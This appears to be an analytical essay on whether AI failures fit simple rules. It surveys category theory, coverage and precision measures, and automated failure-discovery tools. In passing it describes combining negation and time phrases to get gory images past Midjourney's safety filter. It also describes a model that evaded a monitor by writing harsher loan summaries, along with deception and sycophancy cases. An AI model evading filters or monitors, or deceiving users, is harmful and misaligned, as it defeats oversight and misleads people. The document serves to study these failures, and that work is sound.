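# Whether AI Failures Can Be Described by Simple Rules

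## What it means for a failure to fit a rule

A failure report describes a way an AI model goes wrong, for people who did not see the cases behind it. Developers write these reports about their own models, outside testers write them for developers and regulators, and ordinary users share rougher versions with each other. People learn most of what they know about the weaknesses of models tested by others from such reports. How much they can learn from a report depends on the writer's skill, the reader's attention, and the failures themselves. Some failures have something in common that one sentence can state, while others may resemble one another only loosely, in a way nobody has a word for, or hardly at all. Philosophers and psychologists have argued since the 1950s about whether ordinary categories such as games and furniture have definitions, and their findings bear directly on what a failure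 report can do.

Suppose a user asks a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it, how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the model answers two instead of three. Someone then reports that the model makes mistakes when it has to count the letters in a word. A reader who has never seen the model fail can tell, before the model answers, whether a new request asks for a count of letters. Two readers will nearly always agree. A few cases are doubtful, such as a request for a seven-letter synonym.

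Now suppose the report on another model reads, "The model is too agreeable." If a user shows this model a poem and the model praises it, whether the praise is a failure depends on the poem. If another user disputes a correct answer and the model withdraws it, most readers would count that as a failure. If a third user, in grief, writes that nobody could have prevented the accident and the model agrees, readers could well disagree about whether it failed. The report also leaves out which requests trigger the behaviour, so even a reader who recognises it on sight cannot tell in advance which conversations to distrust. The report isn't necessarily careless, since its author may have read five hundred transcripts and be right that they belong together.

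### Coverage, precision and error ratio

A model's failure set is every case, seen or unseen, in which it fails in the way under discussion. Testers see only a sample of these cases, so a report of the failure is partly a guess about the rest. A rule is a condition that determines whether a case belongs to a category, using features that a reader can check one at a time. For example, "The request asks for a count of letters" is a rule with one feature.

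A description of failures can be wrong by missing some of them or by including cases that the model handles well. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, measured both faults to find out which descriptions were worth teaching to users. They divided a set of test cases into those the model got wrong and those it got right, and defined two quantities for any description. (The paper's sentence introducing the two subsets swaps their names, but the formulas are right.) The second quantity is closely related to precision, a standard measure in machine learning.

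- Coverage = failures that match the description ÷ all failures
- Error ratio = failures that match the description ÷ successes that match the description
- Precision = failures that match the description ÷ all cases that match the description

Take 1,000 transcripts, of which 100 are failures, and a description that matches 80 transcripts, 60 of them failures.

| | Failures | Successes | Total |
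|---|---|---|---|
| Match the description | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Do not match | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 60/100, or 0.60. Precision is 60/80, or 0.75. The error ratio is 60/20, or 3. A transcript that fits the description has a three in four chance of being a failure, compared with one in ten for a transcript picked at random. Of the 920 transcripts that do not fit, 40 are failures, about 4 per cent, so failure is less likely among them but still possible.

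Precision and error ratio carry the same information, since an error ratio of r corresponds to a precision of r/(1 + r). Stringham and colleagues consider a pattern worth teaching if its error ratio is at least 0.5, which means the model is wrong at least one time in three. They add that the right cut-off depends on the use, since a pattern on which the model errs one time in four might not be worth teaching in most settings but might well be in medical diagnosis.

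A description can easily avoid either fault by having the other. In the example, "the model sometimes fails on transcripts" has perfect coverage but a precision of 0.10, which is no better than having no description. A description that quotes one failed transcript has perfect precision but a coverage of 0.01. Stringham and colleagues give "complex problem solving" as a phrase that might cover many errors but be too broad to act on, and "linear equations in one variable" as one that leads directly to advice. Failures fit a rule only if a short description of them has both high precision and high coverage.

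Precision also depends on how common failures are in the reader's own transcripts, which the writer of a report seldom controls. Suppose the testers collected hard cases on purpose, and the description above goes to people whose transcripts contain only one failure in a hundred. If it still matches 60 per cent of failures and the same small share of successes (20 in 900), then 1,000 of their transcripts yield 6 true matches and 22 false ones. Coverage stays at 0.60 but precision drops to 0.21, so a match is a much weaker warning of failure, even though the description and the model are the same.

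### Categories without a common feature

People who look for a rule usually assume that the members of a category share something that other things lack. Wittgenstein (1953) argued against that assumption in *Philosophical Investigations*, using the example of games. He told readers to look at whether board games, card games, ball games and the rest have something in common, rather than assume that they must. Players compete in chess but not in patience. Most ball games involve winning and losing, but a child throwing a ball at a wall and catching it does neither. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has almost none of the other features. Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities, which he called "family resemblances" because relatives can resemble one another in build, gait and temperament without all sharing any one trait. He compared the concept to a thread that is strong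 because many fibres overlap, though no fibre runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein anticipated the objection that games do have something in common, since each has at least one of the properties on the list. He called this playing with words, like claiming that something runs through the whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres. His retort works well against a list that stays open, and he held that the list for "game" does stay open because nobody has drawn a boundary around the word. He allowed that people can draw one for a special purpose, but thought they do not need one to use or teach the word. They can explain it by describing a few games and adding that these and similar things are called games.

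All of this came from reflection rather than data. Twenty years later, the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975) collected data in *Family Resemblances*. They chose six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and 20 items in each, from obvious members such as *chair* to marginal ones such as *telephone*. Four hundred students each received six words, one per category, and had a minute and a half per word to list the item's attributes, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and credited attributes to any other items of which they were plainly true.

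The procedure found exactly one attribute shared by all 20 items in four of the six categories, and none in the other two. Three of the four universal attributes were useless as definitions because they also applied to many things outside the category ("you eat it", for fruit). Most attributes that were informative about a category's structure belonged to only some of its members.

Rosch and Mervis also wanted to know why people find some members of a category better examples than others. For each attribute an item had, they counted how many items in the category shared it, then added up these counts to give the item a score. The scores closely matched earlier ratings of how well each item fitted people's idea of the category, with rank correlations between 0.84 (vegetables) and 0.94 (weapons). A chair is a good example of furniture because it shares many attributes with other furniture.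 Psychologists call the best examples of a category, or a mental summary of them, its prototype.

Rosch and Mervis also found that the five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit the figures were 16 and 0. These counts help explain why definitions seem so natural. Rosch and Mervis had noticed that students and audiences kept believing that all members of a category share attributes, even when they could not name one that survived a counterexample. They suggested that people who hear a category name think of its best examples, which do have much in common, and assume the same is true of the whole category. Someone who writes a failure report from the five clearest transcripts could make the same mistake.

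The study has limits that matter for AI failures. Students who write for ninety seconds record what comes readily to mind, and Rosch and Mervis concede that an ingenious philosopher or psychologist can always invent a defining attribute. They also allow that discrete attributes may be a kind of myth, since context can change how people perceive any one of them. The result was also weaker for narrower categories. Students shown pictures of particular cars, chairs or lamps listed many more attributes that all members of a category shared. A broad category can therefore lack a common feature even when its subcategories have several. "Too agreeable" might be a broad category, like furniture, and "withdraws a correct answer when the user objects" a narrower one, like chairs. If so, it would make sense to report the narrower failure.

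Discussions of prototypes often confuse typicality, which is how good an example of a category something is, with graded membership, the stronger idea that a thing can belong to a category to a degree. An ostrich is a poor example of a bird but is wholly a bird, whereas it is hard to say whether a wall clock is furniture at all. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, graded membership, and vagueness*, argues that prototype theory can account for both, because an item's similarity to the prototype would determine how typical it seems and how far it belongs. If misbehaviours are categories with graded membership, some transcripts will be neither failures nor successes, and the columns of the table above will depend on where somebody chose to draw the line. Coverage and precision can still be calculated, but their values will change when the line moves.

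### How long a rule has to be

Members of a family-resemblance category share overlapping features, but no single feature has to be present in all of them. A short description may still fit such a category, and explaining why requires a way to measure how short a rule is.

The usual starting point is a 1961 monograph by Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins. They used eight figures that varied in three two-valued features, such as shape, colour and size, and assigned four of the figures to a category. There are only six types of division if those that differ only by exchanging one feature for another count as the same. In Type I, the simplest, a single feature determines membership. In Type VI, no single feature or pair of features helps, so a learner has to attend to all three or memorise the figures. People learned Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which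 were about equally hard, and finally Type VI.

*Comparing methods of category learning* (Morgan and Johansen, 2020) reports that later experimenters have replicated this order of difficulty many times, although the ranking of the middle types varies. Type II lost its advantage over Types III and IV when the figures varied in dimensions that people do not easily see apart, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. Morgan and Johansen also conclude that the classic figures are unusually easy to describe with short verbal rules. Failed transcripts do not come with three labelled features, so the order may not be exactly the same for them.

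In 2000 the psychologist Feldman proposed an explanation of the order in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*. Any category over yes-or-no features can be described by a formula made of *and*, *or* and *not*, since a formula can list every member in full. For four members with three features each, that list mentions features twelve times. Often a shorter formula is equivalent. For example, "black and square, or white and square" reduces to "square", which mentions one feature, but "black and square, or white and triangular" can't be reduced and has four mentions. Feldman defined a category's complexity as the number of mentions in its shortest equivalent formula. He computed values of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for the six types, which matches the order in which people find them hard.

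He then extended the test to 41 structures, all those with three or four features and two to four members. Participants saw drawings of "amoebas" that differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. They viewed the members and non-members of a species side by side for ten to twenty seconds, then sorted all the amoebas one at a time. They made more mistakes when the shortest formula for the species was longer, and fewer when the species was the smaller of the two groups. Together, these two effects explained about half of the variation in difficulty.

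That is a good result for so simple an idea, but later work weakened it. *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, a 2013 review by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, reports that several of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. The corrected lengths predict difficulty much less well, and the choice of positive label alone accounts for almost 20 per cent of the variation. The table gives the original and corrected lengths, with one example of each type for figures that are square or triangular, black or white, and large or small.

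| Type | Example of a category | Length, Feldman | Length, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Squares | 1 | 1 |
| II | White squares and black triangles | 4 | 4 |
| III | Small triangles and large white figures | 6 | 4 |
| IV | Figures with at least two of: square, black, large | 6 | 5 |
| V | Squares other than the large black one, and the large black triangle | 6 | 6 |
| VI | Figures with an odd number of: square, black, large | 10 | 10 |

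The members of Type IV are the large black square and the three figures that differ from it in one respect. No feature is common to all four, but the large black square is the best example, and the others are grouped around it. Wittgenstein and Rosch and Mervis described this kind of category, yet the rule "at least two of large, black and square" defines Type IV completely.

The same holds on a larger scale, where the formula quickly becomes much longer than the sentence. A case meets an at-least-m-of-n criterion if it shows any m features from a list of n. Written with *and* and *or*, "at least 3 of 5 features" becomes a series of alternatives: features 1, 2 and 3, or features 1, 2 and 4, and so on. There are 10 ways to choose three features from five, and the formula needs all 10, because a case that shows only the three features in one alternative satisfies none of the others. "At least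 5 of 9" needs 126 alternatives of five features each. Brackets shorten such formulas somewhat, but they are still too long for a report, while each criterion fits on one line.

Cases that meet such a criterion can differ widely. Of the 512 possible combinations of nine features, 256 pass the test of "at least 5 of 9". Two cases that pass may share only one feature, and three may have no feature common to all of them. Someone looking for a feature shared by every case would then find none, and might conclude that the failures follow no rule. Under the definition given earlier they do follow one, since a reader can check each of the nine features, count those present, and decide whether the case passes.

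The length of a rule depends on the vocabulary available for writing it. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird raise this objection to Feldman, asking why formulas should contain only *and*, *or* and *not*. They describe an experiment in which people worked out how three switches controlled a light and then put the principle into words. Only 2 per cent of the descriptions were shortest formulas. People used whatever their language offered, including counts of the switches turned to the right. One problem that was hard according to every theory was easy in practice because the light came on when the switches were "all on or all off".

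Wittgenstein's retort about playing with words does not seem to defeat the criterion, provided that the list is closed. Readers can apply "any five of these nine" to a new case, which they could not do with "one or another of these properties, and whatever else turns up". The criterion can also turn out to be false, by missing failures or by matching successes. It draws a boundary for a special purpose, which Wittgenstein allowed. For it to work, somebody has to find the nine features, readers have to be able to recognise each of them, and treating them all as equally important has to do no great harm. Feldman's participants had to work their categories out from examples, whereas readers who are given a criterion only have to apply it, so a category that is hard to discover may still be easy to apply.

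### Graded judgements about sharp categories

Graded ratings do not show that a category of misbehaviour lacks a sharp boundary. If several people scored transcripts for agreeableness from 1 to 7 and their scores spread smoothly over the scale, there could still be a line between the transcripts that show the misbehaviour and those that do not. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated the kind of rating experiment from which Rosch had argued for prototypes. They used some of the usual categories (sports, vehicles, fruit, vegetables) and added categories that have textbook definitions: odd numbers, even numbers, females and plane geometrical figures. People graded those too, and educated adults will report, for instance, that 400 is a better even number than 798.

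In the second experiment, people were quicker to confirm that good examples belonged to a category, even when the category was sharply defined, so the effect was not an artifact of the rating scale. In the third, Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. Participants said it was not for categories such as odd numbers, but still gave graded ratings for them. Armstrong and colleagues sketch an explanation that distinguishes a concept from the procedure people use to recognise its instances. Recognition can depend on similarity, and so come in degrees, even when the concept has a strict definition.

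Smooth scores for agreeableness are therefore compatible with a sharp rule, even one that the raters know. The experiment removes one line of evidence for the family picture but does not refute it. The count of shared attributes in Rosch and Mervis does not depend on typicality ratings, and neither do yes-or-no decisions about membership. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 Princeton students for yes-or-no decisions and 24 others for typicality ratings, and concluded that natural categories have no clear boundary between members and non-members. For AI failures, the corresponding evidence would be a list of the features that failed transcripts share and a record of where people disagree when they have to answer yes or no.

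### Three ways for a description to fail

A failure report may not help its reader because of the failures themselves, the language used to describe them, or how the reader uses that description. The effects look alike from outside, since in each case people keep trusting the model where they should not, but the remedies are very different.

A model's failures may follow no simple pattern. It could fail on a thousand unrelated questions, or fail on a question in the morning and answer it correctly in the afternoon. The shortest accurate description of such failures is a list of them, and any shorter description, however well written, will lose coverage or precision. Stringham and colleagues consider a version of this possibility, in which a model's errors fall into too many types to remember, each too specific to be of much use.

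The failures may also follow a pattern that people can't put into words. A second program could predict them from a blend of features that people neither notice nor name. Psychologists build categories like this for experiments and call them information-integration categories. People can sort them well only by combining unlike features before deciding, not by making a series of separate yes-or-no judgements. For an image model, the pattern might be a faint statistical texture spread over thousands of pixels. An automatic detector could then reach high coverage and high precision even though no sentence describes the failures well.

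Finally, a description may be true and yet the reader may be unable to apply it. The formulas for coverage and precision assume that each case either matches a description or does not. This is nearly true of "asks for a count of letters", but "too agreeable" requires judgement, and the person who wrote the description has trained theirs on hundreds of transcripts that the reader never saw. Suppose that, as in the worked example, the writer marks 80 transcripts as matches, 60 of them failures, and that a reader using the same description marks 200, including the same 60 failures. Coverage is still 0.60, but precision falls from 0.75 to 0.30. Figures computed from the writer's marks alone cannot show this difference. For a similar reason, Stringham and colleagues propose to score a lesson in failure patterns by how well the people who took it can anticipate the model's errors on particular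 cases.

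## The view that failures follow rules people can state

Researchers who build tools for finding errors often assume that a systematic failure has a general description in plain language. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (Tong, Jones and Steinhardt, 2023) defines systematic failures as "generalizable, natural-language descriptions of patterns of model failures". Under this definition, a failure that nobody can describe is not systematic, so it cannot be a counterexample to the view. Researchers can still test whether the descriptions hold for new cases and what share of a model's failures they cover.

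### From failed cases to a sentence

Tong and colleagues built a system, MultiMon, to find failures of CLIP, a model that converts sentences and pictures into lists of numbers called embeddings. Many image generators of the time ran the user's request through CLIP's text encoder and drew a picture from the resulting embedding. If the encoder gives almost the same embedding to "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups", the generator receives almost the same input for both, and at least one of the pictures is likely to be wrong. Tong and colleagues call such a match erroneous agreement. Searching for it doesn't require labelled data, whereas slice discovery algorithms search labelled data for groups of cases on which a classifier does badly.

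MultiMon first compares every pair of sentences in a large collection and keeps the 150 that CLIP encodes most alike among those a second model rates as different in meaning. It then prompts GPT-4 to list the general types of failure in these pairs, describing each specifically enough for someone to produce more cases. Finally, GPT-4 writes new pairs from each description. A new pair counts as a success if CLIP gives it a similarity above 0.88, a level at which about 65 per cent of pairs led to a wrong picture.

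The search produced 14 descriptions of failures, including that CLIP ignores negation, quantifiers such as "few" and "many", and differences in position. New pairs generated from the descriptions were successful at least half the time for 12 of them, and at least three quarters of the time for 7. Two of the researchers also inspected pictures that four image generators made from new pairs, without knowing whether each pair came from MultiMon or from a control version that started from random captions. They found a wrong picture for 80 per cent of MultiMon's pairs and about 20 per cent of the control's.

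These success rates resemble precision, except that GPT-4 generated the new cases. When prompted for examples of a category, it is likely to produce typical ones, so the descriptions may do less well on the sentences that users type. The rates also don't estimate coverage. A generator can draw a wrong picture for a sentence that CLIP does not confuse with any other, and a search for matching pairs misses all such failures.

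People can also work from the descriptions, at least if they helped produce them. Tong and colleagues combined two of the failures, negation and differences in time, to write requests that were harmless as worded but made the image generator Midjourney produce gory pictures despite its safety filter. They wrote many such requests in less than ten minutes.

### When a rule is worth stating

MultiMon leaves it to GPT-4 to decide which patterns are general enough to report. Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors*, had already proposed a numerical criterion, the minimum description length principle. It favours the set of rules that allows someone to transmit the data in the shortest total message:

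Total length = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to state the rules, and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data to a receiver who already has them. Unlike Feldman's formulas, these rules may have exceptions, but exceptions increase L(D | M). A rule is worth stating if it reduces L(D | M) by more than it adds to L(M).

Their algorithm, PREMISE, applies this to questions that a classifier has answered rightly or wrongly. One can picture a sender who has to tell a receiver which words occur in which questions, when the receiver already knows which answers were wrong. If a word occurs mostly in questions with wrong answers, that knowledge narrows down where the word is likely to be, so the sender needs fewer bits to locate it.

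Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions are failures, and "many" occurs in 80 questions, 60 of them failures. The sender needs log₂ C(1000, 80) bits, or about 398, to pick out those 80 questions, where C(1000, 80) is the number of ways to choose 80 things from 1,000. If the sender deals with failures and successes separately, it needs log₂ C(100, 60) + log₂ C(900, 20) bits, or about 228. Now suppose "ducks" also occurs in 80 questions but is equally common among failures and successes.

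| Word | Failures with the word | Successes with the word | Bits, sent together | Bits, sent separately | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| many | 60 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 398 | 228 | 170 |
| ducks | 8 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 398 | 395 | 3 |

The sender must also state which word is treated separately. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, naming one takes about 10 bits, and the other parts of the code add fewer than 20. The rule about "many" therefore takes fewer than 30 bits and saves about 170, while a rule about "ducks" would take far more bits than it saves. With only 50 questions in the same proportions, "many" would occur in 3 of the 5 failures and 1 of the 45 successes. The rule would then save only 9 bits, less than the 10 or so needed to name the word. A real pattern can therefore occur too rarely in a sample to be worth reporting.

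A PREMISE pattern can also require several words together, such as "how" and "many", or exactly one word from a group of near-synonyms, such as "color", "colors" and "colour". There are too many combinations to try them all, so the algorithm starts from single words and keeps adding, extending and merging patterns as long as the total length shrinks.

Hedderich and colleagues ran PREMISE on the errors of Visual7W, a program that answers multiple-choice questions about photographs and was right 54 per cent of the time. The patterns it found included "how many", "what color", "on top of" and "what does … say". For a newer program, LXMERT, it found the counting pattern again but not those for colour and position. PREMISE reports only combinations of words from the questions. The conclusion that a program is bad at counting is the reader's inference, and the pattern gives no evidence about counting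 questions phrased differently.

A second case study concerned a program that labels the names of people, places and organisations in text. Its F1 score, which combines precision and coverage, fell from 0.93 on its usual test data to 0.61 on a more varied collection. PREMISE described the errors with 190 patterns. One group ("God", "Jesus", "Samuel") came from Bible passages where nobody had labelled the names, so those errors were faults in the data. Hedderich and colleagues took the 50 patterns that shortened the total description most, picked five new sentences for each, and trained the program further on them. This raised its F1 score to 0.67, compared with 0.62 after training on randomly chosen sentences.

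The patterns therefore applied beyond the sentences in which PREMISE had found them, although the test measured how useful they were for repairing the program, not for predicting its errors. Each of the 190 patterns is a short rule, but together they are far too long for a person to keep in mind.

### Descriptions, clusters and scores for language models

The words in a question are a poor guide to a language model's errors on long and varied tasks. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore has a language model write the descriptions, as MultiMon does, but gives it better evidence. The system generates questions with checkable answers, some on new topics and some that vary a question the tested model has already failed. It then groups the failures by topic and type of error. For each group, the system gives the describing model failures from the centre and the edge, and pairs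 each edge failure with a similar question that the tested model answered correctly. The edge failures and their paired questions guard against judging a category by its best examples, a mistake that Rosch and Mervis suspected.

One of the resulting descriptions concerns requests to design a database without duplicated information. The model creates a separate table of authors but also keeps an author column in the table of books, so anyone correcting a name must change it in both. This description is close to the ideal failure report because a reader can recognise such a request before the model answers and knows what to look for in the answer.

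Five annotators with a background in computer science rated the descriptions 4.27 out of 5 for faithfulness to the evidence, and slightly higher for specificity and usefulness. When shown four failures from one group and one from another, annotators picked out the odd one 93 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. The failures within a group evidently share something that people can see. But the annotators rated each description next to the failures it summarised, so their ratings do not show that it would help anyone anticipate a new failure. The grouping also left out between 32 and 50 per cent of the failures in the five models for which Huang and colleagues report this figure.

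*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks mainly by which models fail them and gives little weight to their content. Saban collected 2,664 single-turn tasks from six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and compiled the results of 18 models. He kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four leading models had failed, and an algorithm sorted them into 25 clusters. GPT-5.4 then read five of the most central tasks in each cluster and gave the cluster a name.

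To test the clusters, Saban left out one model at a time, rebuilt the clusters from the others, and predicted in which clusters the missing model would fail at least half the tasks. The best method copied the record of the most similar remaining model and reached an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.74 for a majority vote of the other models. AUC is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen cluster on which the model does fail above one on which it does not, so guessing gives 0.5. The test is fair for new models, but it includes no new tasks and does not use the clusters' names, so the result would be the same if the clusters were only numbered.

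In a separate check of an earlier version with 15 clusters, a second language model judged whether ten tasks from each cluster matched the cluster's name. Only 54.7 per cent did. The figure was 93.3 per cent for clusters of arithmetic problems but 30 per cent for the parts of the largest cluster. A cluster can therefore predict failures well even when its name doesn't fit most of its tasks.

Some of the recorded failures may be errors in testing or scoring. All four leading models failed the same 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. In a cluster about business governance, GPT-5.4 failed 96 per cent of the tasks, while the much older Llama-3 70B Instruct failed 7 per cent. Saban took the older models' results from a public leaderboard and tested the newer ones separately, so such an error seems more likely than a lack of business knowledge. A report that GPT-5.4 is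 weak on business governance would be easy to understand and would fit the recorded data, but might well be false.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the demands of tasks instead of from failures. They wrote 18 plain-language rubrics for rating, from 0 to 5 and above, how much a task requires of some ability or kind of knowledge, or how much its unfamiliarity or length adds to the difficulty. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look. This puzzle may require level 4 in understanding other minds and level 0 in quantitative reasoning. They used a language model to apply the rubrics to 16,108 tasks, then used the results of 15 models on those tasks to assign each model an ability level on every scale.

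Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Zhou and colleagues would predict failure and attribute it to the second ability, which is two levels too low. Read strictly, this is an at-least-1-of-n criterion, since the model fails if any demand exceeds the matching ability. A reader who knows the levels could apply it by hand.

For the best predictions, however, Zhou and colleagues train a second program, called an assessor, which learns from a model's past results to estimate success from all the demand levels. On tasks and whole benchmarks it had not learned from, the assessor outperformed predictors that worked directly from the text of the task. This is a much stronger test on new cases than ProbeLLM's ratings or FailureScope's clusters provide. The result supports the claim that people can name what makes tasks hard for a model, but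 it gives less support to the claim that they can state when the model will fail, because the assessor combines the demands and produces only a score.

### What the view needs to be true

The view requires only that a few descriptions, short enough for a report, cover most of the failures that matter, and that readers can recognise the features these descriptions mention. Zhou and colleagues give a reason to expect that ordinary language can supply such descriptions. People coined words such as "smart" and "shy" because the words helped them explain and predict one another's behaviour, and psychologists later built their scales on that vocabulary. But because the vocabulary developed for people, some of it may not fit machines. Zhou and colleagues set aside some human traits, such as processing speed, because those traits reveal little about an AI system.

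Critics can object that these tools find only the failures that are easy to name. PREMISE looks only for combinations of words, MultiMon only for pairs of sentences that CLIP confuses, and ProbeLLM only for wrong answers to questions with known answers. None of them would likely find that a model is too agreeable with a grieving user.

The best reply is that the failures are found before they are named. When Tong and colleagues asked language models to name CLIP's failures without showing them the confused pairs, the models came up with only 2 of the 14, and only 29 per cent of the new cases written from their descriptions confused CLIP. Most of the 14 descriptions therefore came from the evidence and not from familiar complaints. Descriptions can also fail when tested. When Tong and colleagues directed the search towards self-driving cars, four descriptions produced confused pairs more than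 95 per cent of the time, but a fifth, about the attributes of particular objects, did so only 41 per cent of the time.

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, take the separation further. They train one model by trial and error to write questions about photographs for another model, and reward it for valid questions that get a wrong answer and differ from earlier ones. They give it no list of weaknesses to look for, and use other models to label the skills involved only afterwards. Jain and colleagues argue that people who search by hand notice prominent objects and overlook small details, so an automatic search should find failures that nobody thought to look for. Even so, the questioner has to put every question into words, and a question counts only if it has one clear answer, so the method can't find failures that people would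 disagree about.

Defenders of the view can also argue that some failures may lack a description only because too few similar cases have been found. Huang and colleagues allowed only 100 attempts per benchmark for each model, so a pattern that accounts for one failure in a hundred might appear once or not at all, which is too few times to justify stating a rule. A larger search might place some of the undescribed failures in named groups, though it would also find new failures that resemble nothing found so far.

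## The view that misbehaviours are loose families

Most of the tools described so far work on questions with known answers, so there is little doubt about which cases are failures. With deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, people have to decide what counts as a case before they can look for a pattern. On one view, each of these terms names a family-resemblance category, as "game" does. If that is right, someone who reads "the model is sycophantic" has to guess which behaviours the writer saw.

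The families also overlap. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats sycophancy as a form of reward hacking. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) cites a taxonomy that treats it as a form of deception, because a sycophantic answer can leave the user with a false belief. A single flattering reply could therefore be an example of sycophancy, reward hacking and deception.

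### Deception

Researchers who want to test a deception detector, a method for telling when an AI system is trying to deceive someone, need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that such examples do not yet exist. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes honest mistakes and falsehoods that a system produces knowingly but without aiming to mislead.

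They borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape and cannot stop doing so. An opossum plays dead only when it feels threatened, but does so by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will come to believe, and only this case is strategic. All four can cause false beliefs, but so can an honest mistake, so causing false beliefs is too broad a definition of deception.

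A single transcript seldom shows where on this scale a falsehood belongs. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The model began to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. The summaries would look the same whether the model had planned to conceal something or had only acquired a reflex to write harshly about some applicants.

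To tell these apart, a researcher has to find out what the model would have done in other situations. If the dog keeps whining in the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit. With the loan model, a researcher could tell it that nobody checks the summaries and see whether the wording changes. So the label "strategic" is partly a claim about cases that are not in the transcript.

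Role-play makes labelling harder still. One prompt in MASK, a test of honesty, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. The president asks the agent about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it also described its ramrod posture and the adrenaline in its veins, in the style of a novel. MASK would score the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, because an actor who speaks false lines expects the audience to know they are fiction. When they told the model it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini.

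A similar prompt may instead change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make it drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen had no such effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about itself, in which case "I am Qwen" would be a sincere error. They use "belief" to mean only a state that helps predict what the model does.

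In a third case, a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, demanded a one-letter answer, and said that the right answer would help build a biological weapon. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who saw only the letter would record a deception, but few people would do so after reading the explanation.

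Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that each helps but none is enough:

- Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent. They would then catch more cases, but would still have to establish what the model believed, and to decide whether fiction counts as false.
- They could rely on the model's written reasoning. A model that writes down a plan to deceive is easy to label, but a detector tested only on such cases might be detecting the written plan, and would go untested on deception that leaves no written trace.
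- They could train a chosen belief into a model, then catch the model denying it. First they would have to check that the training had worked, which is the original problem again.
- They could study models that act as well as talk, since actions can contradict words. Natural settings, however, offer many more innocent explanations.
- They could hope that a detector built on simple cases also works on strategic ones. It might, but nobody could confirm this without some strategic cases that are confidently labelled.

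This evidence supports the family view less directly than it seems to. Strategic deception has a one-sentence definition, and a category can have a boundary even when its definition is hard to apply. But the definition is not a rule in the sense used here, because a reader cannot check a transcript for intent the way they can check whether a request asks for a count of letters. Smith and colleagues also allow that whether a current model is being deceptive may be underdetermined. Researchers can infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because they have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. They are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its wants, so several combinations of the two may explain the same behaviour equally well. If nothing about the model favours one combination over the others, some cases will be neither deceptive nor honest.

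### Sycophancy

Smith and colleagues exclude flattery from their target, partly because they think researchers can readily measure sycophancy from behaviour. How readily they can measure it depends on which behaviour they choose. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers on sycophancy and sorted the behaviours along two dimensions. A reply may defer to the user's *position* (a factual claim or an opinion) or to the user as a *person* (their traits or emotions), and it may do so explicitly or implicitly. Of these papers, 44 covered explicit agreement with a factual or logical error, while only one covered implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for their work without saying so.

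These choices affect the results. Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on one benchmark, which measures how easily models give in to a user's objections on matters of fact. It was the least sycophantic on another, which measures validation and indirectness in personal advice. Both results could be correct, but reporting either one as "Gemini's sycophancy" would mislead readers.

Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts. Of these, 94.3 per cent agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed about which behaviours count as sycophantic. They broadly accepted deference to a user's position, whether open or subtle. They reliably accepted deference to the user as a person only in explicit forms, such as flattery and unwarranted praise. They were divided over softened feedback, a deferential tone and avoidance of criticism. McCloskey and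 Glucksberg looked for this kind of disagreement over membership in everyday categories.

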